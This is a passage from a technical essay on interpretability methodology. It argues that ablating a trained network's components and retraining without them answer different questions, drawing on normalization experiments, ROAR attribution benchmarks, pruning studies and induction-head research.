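The second row is the control for the last. It uses the same channel groups but a separate mean and scale at each position. The networks and their training are otherwise the same.

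Averaged over five levels of difficulty, with normalization pooled in groups, ablating the component lowered performance by 0.351 and retraining without it lowered performance by 0.042, a ratio of 8.3. With the per-position control, the ratio was 1.2. On real human haplotypes (the variants along one copy of a chromosome), pooled normalization gave drops of 0.292 and 0.018, a ratio of 16.1. This last ratio is imprecise because the drop from retraining is small and had a standard deviation of 0.011 between runs, but the two drops still differ by 27 percentage points.

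Tian's explanation is that each block contains its own normalization layers, so deleting the blocks also removes part of the path that carries the summary. The first block still normalizes along the sequence, but its weights were trained to work with the missing layers. A network trained with only one block learns to get the summary from the layers it has. The ablation therefore makes the deleted blocks look necessary for context that normalization could have supplied without them.

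The table supports the claim about the retrained network better than the claim about the ablated one. The accuracy lost to ablation barely differs between the rows, and almost the whole change in the ratio comes from the accuracy lost after retraining. The ablation losses had little room to differ because the ablated networks scored close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, at about 0.55 with group pooling and 0.51 with the control. The experiment shows that a new network can replace the blocks with pooled statistics. An ablation that removes either the path or the convolutions and keeps the other would be needed to measure how much the trained network loses from each.

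A milder cut removed only the six blocks with the longest range and left accuracy further above chance. Ablated networks kept 53% of their above-chance accuracy, while networks retrained without those blocks kept 93%. This gap widened as the populations became harder to tell apart. The share kept fell from 79% to 28% with ablation, but only from 97% to 90% with retraining. Someone with only the ablation results would conclude that harder versions of the task need much more long-range context.

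### When the path closes

The summary becomes less useful as labels switch more often. At 0.29 switches per sequence, widening the receptive field from 9 to 2,049 positions raised the accuracy of newly trained networks by 0.045 with pooled normalization and by 0.374 with the per-position control. At 9.89 switches, the gains were 0.169 and 0.215. Tian also expects the summary not to help if every sequence contains equal shares of both labels, because it would then be the same every time. Tian has not tested this.

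The path also requires a layer that computes its statistics along the sequence from the current input at inference. BatchNorm pools along the sequence during training but uses stored constants at inference, so its cross terms become exactly zero. Tian read the code of 13 published sequence-labeling models and found only two with a layer that creates the path.

Normalization does not link different tokens in ordinary transformers either. LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a separate scale for each token, so $S$ contains only that token's entries and the derivative with respect to any other token is zero. For LayerNorm, the Jacobian above still applies within a token and describes how components writing to the same position affect one another. When Tian gave a small transformer sequence-pooled normalization, its accuracy was within 0.0025 of a per-position version's, because attention already gave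 the model access to the whole sequence.

The factors of 8.3 and 16.1 therefore don't carry over to attention heads or MLP layers in language models. Ablation can even understate what a component was doing there, because self-repair hides part of the effect.

### Retraining as a test of attribution

Researchers working on image classifiers met the same problem earlier when they removed pixels rather than components. Attribution methods score each pixel by its importance to the classifier's output. Researchers commonly check these scores by blanking out the top-scoring pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls, but the classifier wasn't trained on such images.

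Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much retraining changes the effect of a removal. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input. Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), scores attribution methods by the accuracy of classifiers retrained without the pixels each method chooses. Three widely used methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

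*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; a different Hooker) makes a similar argument in statistics. Shuffling one variable between examples can give a fixed model impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, and the score then depends on how the model extrapolates. One of their remedies is to drop the variable and fit a new model.

But a new model may not use the same information as the old one. If two pixels are interchangeable, the original classifier might use only the first, while a classifier retrained without it can use the second. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one that produced the scores. *GANMEX* (2020), which presents an attribution method, therefore treats ROAR more as an indicator of the dataset's key features.

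Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a map of pixel scores can get a better ROAR score without containing more information about the classifier. They blurred the maps, which cannot add such information, and the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurred maps tend to remove solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained classifiers were 71% accurate when half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

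### Retraining after pruning

Pruning shrinks a trained network by deleting parts of it, and the smaller network is usually then trained further. Researchers compare training it from the surviving weights with training it from new random ones. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that starting from random weights worked at least as well when the pruning had removed whole channels or layers from convolutional networks. One pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.6% on ImageNet with its inherited weights and 73.0% from scratch. But when the pruning had removed individual weights, networks trained from scratch did worse on ImageNet than those that kept their surviving weights.

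*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for whole channels, because pruned networks retrained at a suitable learning rate did better than networks trained from scratch. The result of a retraining comparison therefore depends on how well each network was trained, and a poorly trained replacement can make a component look necessary.

The answer also depends on how long the training lasts. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it in various ways, and trained each pruned model on another 50 billion. They compared these models with new ones of the same shape by average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

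| What the pruning removed | Pruned model | New model, 50 billion tokens | New model, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Channels (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

The new models were worse in every case when trained on 50 billion tokens. When trained on as many tokens as the whole pruning procedure had used, they overtook the models that had lost whole layers but not those that had lost individual weights. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra training can replace what is preserved by coarse pruning but not by fine pruning. FLAP is an exception because it removes channels and still kept its advantage.

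### The retrained model is a different model

If a model trained without the component performs nearly as well, then some model can do the task without it. The original model may still need the component, and the two models may work differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gives an example from networks trained on modular addition, such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Some networks represent the numbers as angles and add them, while others use a different method, and changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can change which method it uses. Training without a component also changes the architecture, so it could cause a similar switch.

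How different the two methods are depends on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. But an ablation acts on particular neurons or heads, so its effect can differ between two networks that share an abstract algorithm.

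Work on induction heads in language models addresses both claims. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training does little to encourage these heads. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters in the usual way, and another that got no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens it could predict by copying what followed an earlier identical pair of tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads developed a strong induction pattern, compared with one in the altered model.

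The altered model was much worse at repeating random sequences, but not at tasks where it had to infer a rule from examples and produce a new answer, such as naming a country's capital. It averaged 19.5% on 34 of these tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the correct answer, so copying could not help, it scored 22.1% against the ordinary model's 15.1%. A model therefore doesn't need a full set of strong induction heads to learn these tasks. But training weakened the induction heads without eliminating them, so the result doesn't show whether a model needs any. It also doesn't show whether the ordinary model uses its induction heads for these tasks.

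In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) removed the strongest induction heads from models with up to 1 billion parameters. Performance on tasks learned from examples fell more than it did after removing random heads. They also trained models on text with added copying exercises. These models showed more induction activity, but removing their strongest induction heads did less relative damage than in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz attribute this to redundancy, with the extra training spreading the same function over more heads.
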